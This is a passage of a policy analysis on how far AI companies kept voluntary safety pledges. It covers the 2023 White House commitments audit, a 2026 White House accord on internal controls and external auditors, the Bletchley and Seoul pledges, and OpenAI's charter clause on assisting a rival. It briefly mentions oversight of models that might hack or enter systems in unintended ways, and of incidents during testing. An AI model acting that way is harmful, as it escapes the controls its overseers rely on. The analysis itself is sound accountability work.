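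Several people who spoke to Transformer defended the commitments as a good first step because companies could adopt them faster than Congress could pass a law, and policymakers could see prototypes of possible rules tested in practice. But Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, doubted that voluntary testing would be enough indefinitely, and said that external assessments would eventually need "teeth".

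### How the audit worked

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive assessment. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage of the text, and scored all sixteen companies on them. A company got a point if its own public disclosures up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the passage asked. The researchers counted blog posts, technical reports, policies and similar documents, but not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company could control its score by deciding what to publish.

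The four researchers collected documents by hand, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more. For anything specific to a model, they judged the company by its flagship at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two of them scored every case independently and had to give a source and a quotation for each judgement. They agreed on 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6%, and all four discussed the rest. This is moderate agreement, since two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

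One promise was "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it." The researchers gave a company the point only if it restricted the weights themselves to authorised staff who needed access for their role. Limits on access to data or code did not count.

Cohere had written that it limited access to its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed it, but it scored zero because securing the cloud is not the same as securing the weights. Anthropic also scored zero because its safety framework described tools for managing access but did not state that they restricted access to weights. Google got the point for access controls that admitted only personnel with a business need.

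Google's evidence, though, came from a general document on how it protects its production services, and the researchers' summary of it does not mention weights either. Unless the document is more specific than the summary, it is hard to see why Google passed and Cohere failed. None of the three judgements required checking who could actually open the weight files.

### The scores

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average was 53% in the full version of the audit, the source of these figures, and 52% in the conference abstract by Wang and colleagues.

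| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 2 |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 17% (23% in the detailed tables) | 0 (1 in the detailed tables) |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 34% | 3 |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 14 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 1 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 1 |
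| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 |

The two figures for model-weight security differ because the audit scores Palantir inconsistently. Its abstract gives an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero, and the list of eleven includes Palantir. The detailed tables give Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 22.9% and leaves ten companies at zero. Weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment under either figure.

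Companies did worst on several of the promises that matter most for severe risks. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the list. They were also the only two to receive credit for sharing information with the government, because their agreements let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. Five companies had published evaluations of severe risks such as biological weapons or threats to child safety.

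Early signatories scored higher, and so did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. All six had also signed in July 2023, so the two comparisons divide the companies in nearly the same way. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%, below the September group's average. One company is weak evidence, but its result does not suggest that signing early raised a company's score.

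Forum membership raised scores directly because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two of the 30 indicators, both about sharing information. This could explain at most 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap between members and non-members. Much of the rest may reflect the kind of company that joins. Leading developers have more staff to write technical reports and more people asking for them.

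### What the scores can and cannot show

A zero can mean that a company disclosed nothing or that it did nothing, so a company could have kept seven of the eight commitments in private and scored zero on all seven.

Companies have the strongest case for secrecy on weight security, where a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that others could disclose more without harm. That seems right for a statement that an insider-threat programme exists, but is less clear for details of who has access and how the controls work. The low scores on weight security therefore mean that the public has little reason for confidence, not that eleven companies left their weights unprotected.

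Some indicators also require more than the companies promised. Companies could meet the commitment on outside reports in either of two ways, but the researchers scored each way as a separate indicator. Google added AI systems to its existing bug bounty, which is all the text required, and got half marks. Adobe, Amazon, Inflection and Meta also got half marks. If either way were enough for full marks, the average score for this commitment would be 50% instead of 34%.

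The scoring is generous elsewhere. A company whose flagship model produced no images or sound got the points for all four watermarking indicators by default. Without those indicators, Anthropic's score would fall from 80% to 77% and Cohere's from 43% to 35%. Meta earned the child-protection point for partnering with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

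Yes-or-no scoring also does not measure how much effort a developer made, which is where competitive pressure would probably show first. A developer that cut its red-teaming from six weeks to one would keep its point if it still described a full exercise. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming. The researchers excluded press reports and leaks, so an account like the Washington Post's could not have lowered any score.

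The audit covers only companies that signed, at a single date, and has no scores from before July 2023. It therefore cannot show what the signatories would have done without the pledge. Wang and colleagues seem aware of this, since they recommend that companies report whether a commitment changed what they did. Researchers could partly fill the gap by applying the same 30 indicators to documents from early 2023 and to non-signatories such as Mistral and xAI. If both groups improved equally, the pledge probably made little difference. If only the signatories improved, the pledge might be the reason, although companies that already planned to improve may also have been more willing to sign.

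The researchers credit Anthropic with keeping a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and matches them to the actions it has taken, a practice others could copy. They stress that the page does not prove Anthropic met their standard. But it gives outsiders specific claims to check, which is better than what some other companies offered. Meta, for example, claimed to have fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, and Salesforce cited a bug bounty without specifying that it covered AI systems.

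### The Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is even shorter, with one page of text and one page of signatures. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from six companies. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

Companies had mostly promised particular activities in 2023, such as red-teaming and watermarking, but in the 2026 Accord they promised a four-layer structure for checking their own work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clauses at length. The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the milestones that CNA (2026) reported.

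| Layer | Promise of September 2026 | Milestone agreed on 3 December | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Which areas the controls must cover, and how strict the minimum is |
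| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | What powers the team has |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and what access they get |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Whether anyone outside learns the result |

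Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise, targeted at the right companies, and open to public verification.

The Accord is imprecisely worded. It calls for "robust" controls "around areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, without stating what would make a control robust. The December agreement refers instead to "critical areas", which were still not fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which relays reporting by Semafor. The milestones are more precise. They set a deadline of 31 December for having an auditor under contract, whereas the pledge to "advance privacy" had no deadline. But hiring an auditor is only the start of what the third layer promises, and the milestones include no date for a first audit.

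The Accord is somewhat better targeted than the 2023 pledges. Its signatories do not include companies such as Palantir and Scale AI, which generally do not build models. It covers both the training and the use of models, whereas the 2023 duty to red-team applied only to major public releases. The wider scope matters because the incidents that preceded the Accord happened during tests, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported.

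The six companies made identical promises, although Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. The text refers to "every company" that trains and deploys frontier models. As Crowell & Moring point out, few companies train such models but many deploy them, and it is unclear whether the deployers will follow an agreement they did not sign. Of the sixteen companies that joined the 2023 commitments, only five signed in 2026. Amazon did not sign, although its founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting, according to the Hindustan Times.

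Public verification is the weakest part of the Accord. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish a finding. An auditor who discovered that a company had switched off a safeguard to meet a launch date would tell its directors. They might act on it, and a director who ignored a written warning could have trouble explaining that later, but rivals and the public would not necessarily find out. Under the keep-or-defect condition, the Accord makes it more likely that someone inside the company detects a breach, but does much less to help the people who could impose a loss detect it.

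Unlike the 2023 commitments, the Accord has officials who follow up. The task force has already met the signatories and obtained dates from them. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it was given 120 days from 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report would be due at the start of February 2027, just after the last milestone, but it does not have to assess compliance. There is also no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

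The Accord also requires little that would put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Crowell & Moring observe that many developers already have internal safety teams, so the second layer may require nothing new of them. No clause requires a company to delay or withhold a model. The most demanding promise is to fix whatever problems the auditors and teams identify, but the text does not require the company to do so before release. A signatory could meet every milestone and still release models as fast as before, so compliance by all six would be weak evidence that companies keep their pledges under competitive pressure.

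The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The meetings might help each signatory trust that the others are accepting the same burdens, but they may be legally risky, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing companies of coordinating to slow AI development.

### Who may audit an AI company

The external audit would add the most to what companies already do, and it has caused the most dispute. Desai (2026) objected in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method.

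Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different assessments. One might hire a firm to assess controls that the firm had helped design, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the most serious risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' own work. She runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so stricter rules on accreditation would probably bring it business. Her objection is still a good one, since anyone can check it against the text of the commitment.

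Auditing AI systems is difficult partly because few people have all the necessary skills. Assurance firms are used to examining a company's internal controls and evidence. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, but may never have audited an organisation. Desai argues that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. The Accord refers to an "auditor or evaluator", which allows people from either background.

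Under Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test safeguards, red-team models and supply Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*. The evaluators can observe models during training, speak directly to staff and report incidents, which is far more than a reader of public documents can do.

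But Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work. It has acknowledged that the industry has no settled standards for evaluators' access or reporting and no settled way to fund evaluators, and it would prefer the money to come eventually from the state or a shared pool. It is also talking to non-profits, including METR, about pilots that the non-profits would fund themselves. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asked whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight. A paid evaluator can be honest, as many financial auditors are, but a large contract gives it a reason to keep the client. A non-profit that funds its own work might be more convincing, even if it could afford to send only a few people.

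### What the companies had delivered by early December 2026

By early December, no signatory appears to have publicly announced that it had hired an auditor under the Accord or held the board review. The first deadline was still weeks away.

The Accenture arrangement comes closest to a kept promise, and Anthropic could reasonably present it as meeting the third layer. But it is a poor example of the Accord's influence, because Anthropic describes it as carrying out a commitment from Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published earlier in September, before the Accord existed. Anthropic would presumably have gone ahead without the White House.

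The only step due by 31 December that a company must take publicly is announcing its process for putting internal controls in place. A company could form its team and hire its auditor without telling anyone but the government. Outsiders will have to rely on the company, the auditor or an official to find out whether it did.

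## The record of the Bletchley and Seoul summit pledges

Companies made safety pledges at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. They have had far longer to fulfil these pledges than to fulfil the Accord, and several organisations have checked which companies have done so.

### Access for government testers

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), to do its share of the testing agreed at Bletchley. According to an April 2024 Politico report relayed by Computer Weekly, three developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had not yet given the institute early access to their models. The fourth, London-based Google DeepMind, had given the institute's testers access.

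Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to satisfying a different tester in every country and said Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. But Meta had joined a statement with ten governments and the European Union, so it could have foreseen that more than one of them would want to test its models.

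AISI gave a more positive account in May 2024. It had tested one frontier model before deployment, and it described "real engagement from the leading companies". This is consistent with Politico's account, since one early test is roughly what we would expect if a single developer had cooperated. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models and called this a breach of the Bletchley agreement. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused and publish its justification.

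Sources disagree about which companies committed to early access. The four developers Politico named included Meta, while the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. A company on only one list can plausibly deny that it broke a promise.

Access improved later in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government examine major new models before their general release, as Silicon UK reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. By that November, the British institute had tested 16 models in a year, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). Some of those tests were on models already available to the public, so the figure is not a count of kept promises. Officials also said that developers had come forward because the institute was "world leading". If so, they may have come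 for its expertise more than because of the pledge.

The most serious setback came in September 2026. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report, which TNW had not verified, that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. In April, the institute had published its evaluation of an earlier Mythos model, the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network.

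Competitive pressure does not explain Anthropic's decision very well. The company reportedly gave comparable American organisations access, so it was apparently willing to spend time on outside testing. British officials suspected that American companies were following the lead of a more protectionist White House. In June, the US government had temporarily stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave no public reason for its decision, and it may have had an ordinary one. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release around the same time, so the practice had not ended. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, still called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent", and the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that a tester that depends on volunteers has no real power.

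A company can also keep a promise to test before release while thousands of its own staff, and the agents they run, already use the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that, of the companies it grades, only OpenAI had disclosed how its external tests relate to internal use of the model. OpenAI said that the testers finished only after a period of broad internal use.

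### What the Seoul text asks for

The Seoul commitments go beyond giving testers access to models. Companies promised to write down in advance what would make a model too dangerous, and to hold back any model they could not make safe enough. The text groups its eight numbered commitments under three outcomes: managing risk (1 to 5), accountability (6) and transparency (7 and 8). The table draws on the copy archived by AGORA.

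| Commitment | What the company promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | To assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment | Whether to assess before and during training, and whether to consider outside evaluations ("as appropriate") |
| II. Thresholds | To set levels at which severe risks would be intolerable, and check whether a model has breached them | Where the levels lie, and whether to consult its government |
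| III. Mitigations | To explain how it will choose and apply safeguards | Which safeguards |
| IV. Processes at a threshold | To set out what it intends to do, and to continue only if remaining risks stay below the threshold | Whether they do ("if they assess") |
| V. Investment | To keep improving its ability to do all this | How much to spend |
| VI. Accountability | To follow I to V, and assign roles and "sufficient resources" | What is sufficient |
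| VII. Public transparency | To publish how it is carrying out the commitments | What to withhold as risky or commercially sensitive |
| VIII. Outside involvement | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models and framework | Whether they take part ("if at all") |

The fourth commitment includes the promise that drew the most attention. In the extreme, signatories will not develop or deploy a model at all "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives a biology student substantial help in making a pathogen, and its own tests show that its new model reaches that level. The company chooses filters to block dangerous questions, judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, and releases the model on schedule. An outside expert might think the filters are weak, but the company has kept its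 promise as long as it made that judgement honestly.

A definition at the end of the text limits this freedom. Under it, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which would rule out a threshold as vague as "unacceptable danger". But the definition does not specify who should be able to make the assessment. If only the company can, the limit helps only its own managers.

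The text makes no exception for a company whose rival releases a dangerous model first. A signatory that wanted to hold back only if others did would have to rely on the general provision that lets its approach "evolve" if it explains why. Whether removing the restriction entirely counts as evolving is open to interpretation. Four of the leading signatories have since loosened their promises to pause.

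One argument for leaving so much of the pledge open was that the original signatories included an Emirati research institute, a Korean search company and several large American companies, and nobody in 2024 knew how to measure most of the risks. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the pledge to speed up shared standards and help the public judge individual companies, according to the UK government. The prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but thought regulation would have to accompany it. Even Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to the signatory xAI, presented the pledge as a foundation for domestic rules.

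The signatories also agreed to a list of current best practices, from red-teaming to watermarks, that closely repeats most of the White House commitments of 2023. Companies such as Google and Meta had already made most of these promises. The new requirement was the safety framework, which each company had to publish before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

### Who published a framework

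Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already published detailed policies. The UK government added further signatories to its page on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. By the December 2025 edition of METR's report, there were twenty signatories, and twelve had published a framework. The four new signatories were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

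Other people have reached different totals from the same documents. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists IBM and Samsung separately from its group of twelve companies. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Counting every document, including these two, gives fourteen. Counting only documents from the original sixteen signatories gives ten, or twelve with IBM and Samsung, but these are not the same twelve companies as METR's.

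METR also recorded which elements each framework contains. In the combined records, the number of frameworks that qualify falls quickly as the criteria get closer to what the companies promised.

| What a signatory had done by December 2025 | Number | Companies that drop out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the pledge | 20 | |
| Published a document of some kind | 14 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
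| Published a framework for frontier AI, by METR's count | 12 | IBM, Samsung |
| Set capability thresholds in it | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Also gave conditions for halting deployment | 8 | Magic |
| Also gave conditions for halting development | 6 | Amazon, xAI |

The six remaining companies are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other fourteen did not necessarily break the pledge, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by things other than capability, such as the setting in which people use a model. Nvidia sorts its models into risk categories partly on that basis. But the pledge covered both developing and deploying a dangerous model, and by METR's reading Amazon and xAI had published conditions only for stopping deployment.

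The timing of publication is more encouraging. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR listed seven signatories with no framework, in addition to IBM and Samsung. Eleven had therefore published something, in at least one case a draft, compared with three before Seoul. Only Nvidia left the list over the next nine months. The summit and its deadline seem to have prompted companies that were willing to write a framework, but the passing of the deadline seems to have had little effect on the rest. Lawmakers in the European Union and California were also moving towards requiring similar documents, which may explain some of the publications.

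In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that two of the missing companies, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had not published a framework.

Neither Mistral nor Z.ai seems to have just forgotten its pledge. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme AI risks "distraction tactics" that help large companies lobby for rules against small ones. Someone with that view would have little reason to write a policy on extreme risks, but this doesn't explain why Mistral signed. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, praised the pledge in Seoul and later signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be built safely. His company still has not published the document it promised, though doing so would be a much more modest step than a prohibition.

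Companies that have not published a framework may still have one. Mistral, for example, has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so it may have written one that outsiders cannot read. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made their own pledge in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Chinese rules already require some assessments, but these mostly cover content and security rather than catastrophic risks. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require frontier developers to maintain frameworks with capability thresholds.

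### How good the frameworks are

A company could meet the Paris deadline with a two-page statement of intentions. To find out what the companies had committed to, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, and took their criteria largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they published a score with quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

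Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low, but the researchers acknowledge that a field this young could hardly match industries with decades of practice. As a second benchmark, they therefore calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing practice on every criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median.

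| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though a company needs no scientific breakthrough to appoint an executive responsible for risk or let internal auditors examine its safety decisions. The median score for having such an executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The companies have a better excuse on analysing risks, where even the best practices add up to only 39%. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

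Stelling and colleagues also found that companies kept their discretion when it would matter most. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, and leave it unclear who can veto a release. Several measure risk relative to what competitors have already released. If each company may take as much risk as its competitors, one careless release raises the level of risk that all of them may accept, and none has to break its framework. In the keep-or-defect condition, such a clause lets the company avoid the loss *L*, because outsiders have no breach to punish.

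The criteria behind Anthropic's score of 34% cover much more than its Seoul pledge did, so the score does not mean that the company kept a third of the pledge. The criteria also concern what a document contains, not how good each measure is or whether the company carries it out, so a developer with careful engineers but a document with little detail would score badly.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its latest edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged across the domains. Four indicators cover safety frameworks, and a separate one records whether the company kept the Seoul pledge.

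| Company | Signed in Seoul or later | Framework published | Grade for frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

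xAI has a framework and Z.ai does not, but only one step separates their grades. The panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams. It faulted xAI because nothing in its framework connects a breached threshold to a decision about release, so the thresholds do not bind the company to anything. Signing the pledge earned hardly any credit by itself. Mistral, which signed, got the same grade as DeepSeek, which did not.

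Higher-ranked companies also had weaknesses in their frameworks. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group, and the panel could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release over its executives' objections. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with another finding from the index, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

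Both assessments rate Anthropic's framework the best but still find large gaps in it. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the index used SaferAI's indicators for frameworks and some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the grading. Panel members could also weight the indicators as they liked, so two members who described a company's conduct in the same way might grade it differently.

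The Future of Life Institute grades companies but is also an advocacy organisation. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, promoted by the institute, that calls for a ban on superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A developer that disagrees with the institute's politics could therefore lose some credit in the information sharing domain, but not in the grades for frameworks.

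Verification is the harder problem. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are true. For the Seoul pledge, it lists Anthropic's framework as having most of its safeguards in operation, based on Anthropic's own survey answer. It lists OpenAI, which adopted its first framework in 2023, with implementation still in progress. Anthropic may be further along than OpenAI, or it may just describe itself more generously.

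### xAI's late framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. The draft promised a revised version within three months. In May, a watchdog group called the Midas Project pointed out that the three months were over and no new version had appeared. xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July. The finished framework, which is the one later graded in the index, carries the date of 20 August 2025.

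Critics mainly objected that the draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, so it put no limits on anything the company was selling or about to sell. If a signatory can satisfy the pledge with a document that covers no existing model, the deadline means very little. By the time xAI published the finished version, it had already released the model that a framework delivered on time would have covered.

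xAI does not seem to have explained the delay in public, but it has a reasonable defence on the wording. The Seoul text required signatories to publish a framework by the summit and did not specify that it had to be final. xAI published one, whereas several other signatories published nothing and attracted less criticism. Had it left out the three-month promise, there would have been no second deadline to miss.

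That defence works better for the Seoul pledge than for xAI's own promise, which set a precise deadline that the company missed by more than three months. The finished policy is not especially firm either. According to METR, it sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize" to manage risk. There is no good evidence that rivalry caused the delay. A young company with few safety staff might have been late anyway, although xAI did finish Grok 4 in that time.

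### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public. It did not publish a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, until about three weeks later, and the first version of the card was short.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had promised to report publicly on what its models can do and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing them. The signatories were partly concerned that if one of the richest developers could publish its safety results weeks after a launch, smaller ones would see little reason to do better.

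Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks and that the outside testers included Britain's AISI. Earlier in the year, Google had said that it considered the March version experimental and would publish full documentation when the model became generally available.

The text supports Google on timing. The first commitment requires a company to *assess* a model before deploying it, but the transparency commitments set no deadline, so a company that tests in February and reports in April has kept both. The text gives much less support to the "experimental" label, because the commitments apply to any frontier model a company deploys, with no exception for previews, and a model that millions of people can use carries the same dangers under any label.

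The parliamentarians had a stronger argument about the purpose of the promise. A safety report lets outsiders object while an objection can still change something, and a report published three weeks after launch is too late for that. Similarly, Google said that AISI had tested the model, but this leaves open whether AISI had access before the public did, which is what matters under the Bletchley agreement.

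Competition is a plausible cause of the delay. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks that spring, and a launch team would rather not wait for test results to be written up. But poor planning would explain the delay just as well, since Google could have published the card on launch day if it had started writing earlier.

### From a document to a decision

A count of published frameworks shows which companies had produced the documents they promised by a given date. Eight signatories had not produced one that METR would count. The count does not establish that a framework changed what a company did.

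If a new model's test results fall below every threshold and it goes on sale as planned, the developer has complied with its framework but might have done the same without one. A launch is informative only if the results exceed a threshold, or if the tests overrun and the developer has to choose between finishing them and keeping the launch date. METR's lists and the two sets of grades don't identify such cases because they cover the documents and the companies' general practices, not individual launches.

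A framework might also have effects that outsiders cannot see. An engineer who wants another week of testing can cite a published paragraph instead of relying on her own opinion, and a manager who refuses has to explain why it does not apply. Publication also gives journalists and former employees something specific to compare with the company's conduct, which probably raises both *p* and *L*. These effects are plausible, but METR's count does not distinguish companies where they are strong from companies where staff ignore the framework.

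To tell the two apart, outsiders would need a short record of each major release, written at the time. It would give the launch date the company had planned before testing, the version of the framework then in force, the test results, the name of whoever approved the release, and anything the company changed because of the results. The seventh Seoul commitment covers public transparency on how companies carry out their commitments, so a signatory could publish such a record without promising anything new.

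## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

In their joint pledges, AI companies promised to test models, report on them and, in extreme cases, hold one back. OpenAI's charter goes much further. It says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." More than eight years after publishing the charter, OpenAI has never acted on this promise, though some critics think it already should have.

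### What the clause asks for

Unlike OpenAI's safety framework, which applies to its own models, this promise depends on another developer's project. That project has to meet several conditions, most of which OpenAI left undefined.

The project must be value-aligned and safety-conscious. A generous reader might apply these words to any developer that has a safety policy and says it aims to benefit humanity, while a strict reader might want proof that the developer can control what it is building. Probably no company could provide that proof today.

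The project must also be close to AGI, which the charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A model could outperform every mathematician and programmer and still not meet this definition if it could not do most other paid jobs. The promise also applies only if the rival is closer to AGI than OpenAI is.

OpenAI's one example of a trigger was "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." It makes sense for the trigger to come before the rival succeeds, because afterward OpenAI would have nothing left to assist. But OpenAI wrote only that a typical condition "might be" this, and it did not specify who would estimate the chance. A rival could therefore have a better-than-even chance of success without OpenAI being clearly obliged to do anything.

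OpenAI left the terms to "case-by-case agreements". Stopping was a simpler idea in 2018, when it did research and had no commercial products. Today it could mean that OpenAI stops training more powerful models but keeps selling ChatGPT, or that it closes the business. Assistance could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computers.

The name "merge-and-assist" reflects a statement of March 2019 rather than the charter, which does not mention a merger. In that statement, OpenAI (2019) said it was "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization" to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise, even if investors got reduced payouts or none.

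### What investors accepted in 2019

OpenAI initially presented the charter as a governing document. Clark (2018), who worked there at the time, ended his testimony to Congress with the charter and said it governed how the organisation approached its mission.

A year later, OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing and set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake, as could happen if OpenAI stepped aside for a rival. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

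Microsoft may have negotiated an exception to the clause. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that Dario Amodei, then in charge of safety at OpenAI, had pushed for the clause and made it his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any merger under the clause. The account draws on Amodei's own notes, and he now runs a competitor, so it should be treated with some caution. If the account is right, OpenAI gave an investor the power to block the merger it had publicly offered four months earlier. The veto might still have left OpenAI free to stop work, or to help a rival without merging.

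OpenAI probably came closest to a merger in November 2023. According to press reports at the time, the directors who had just dismissed Sam Altman approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and becoming chief executive, and he declined. Nobody appears to have invoked the clause publicly. Its conditions would have been hard to meet, since most observers considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the best model available. The directors were also looking for someone to run OpenAI, not deciding whether Anthropic was about to build AGI.

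### How the promise survived the restructuring

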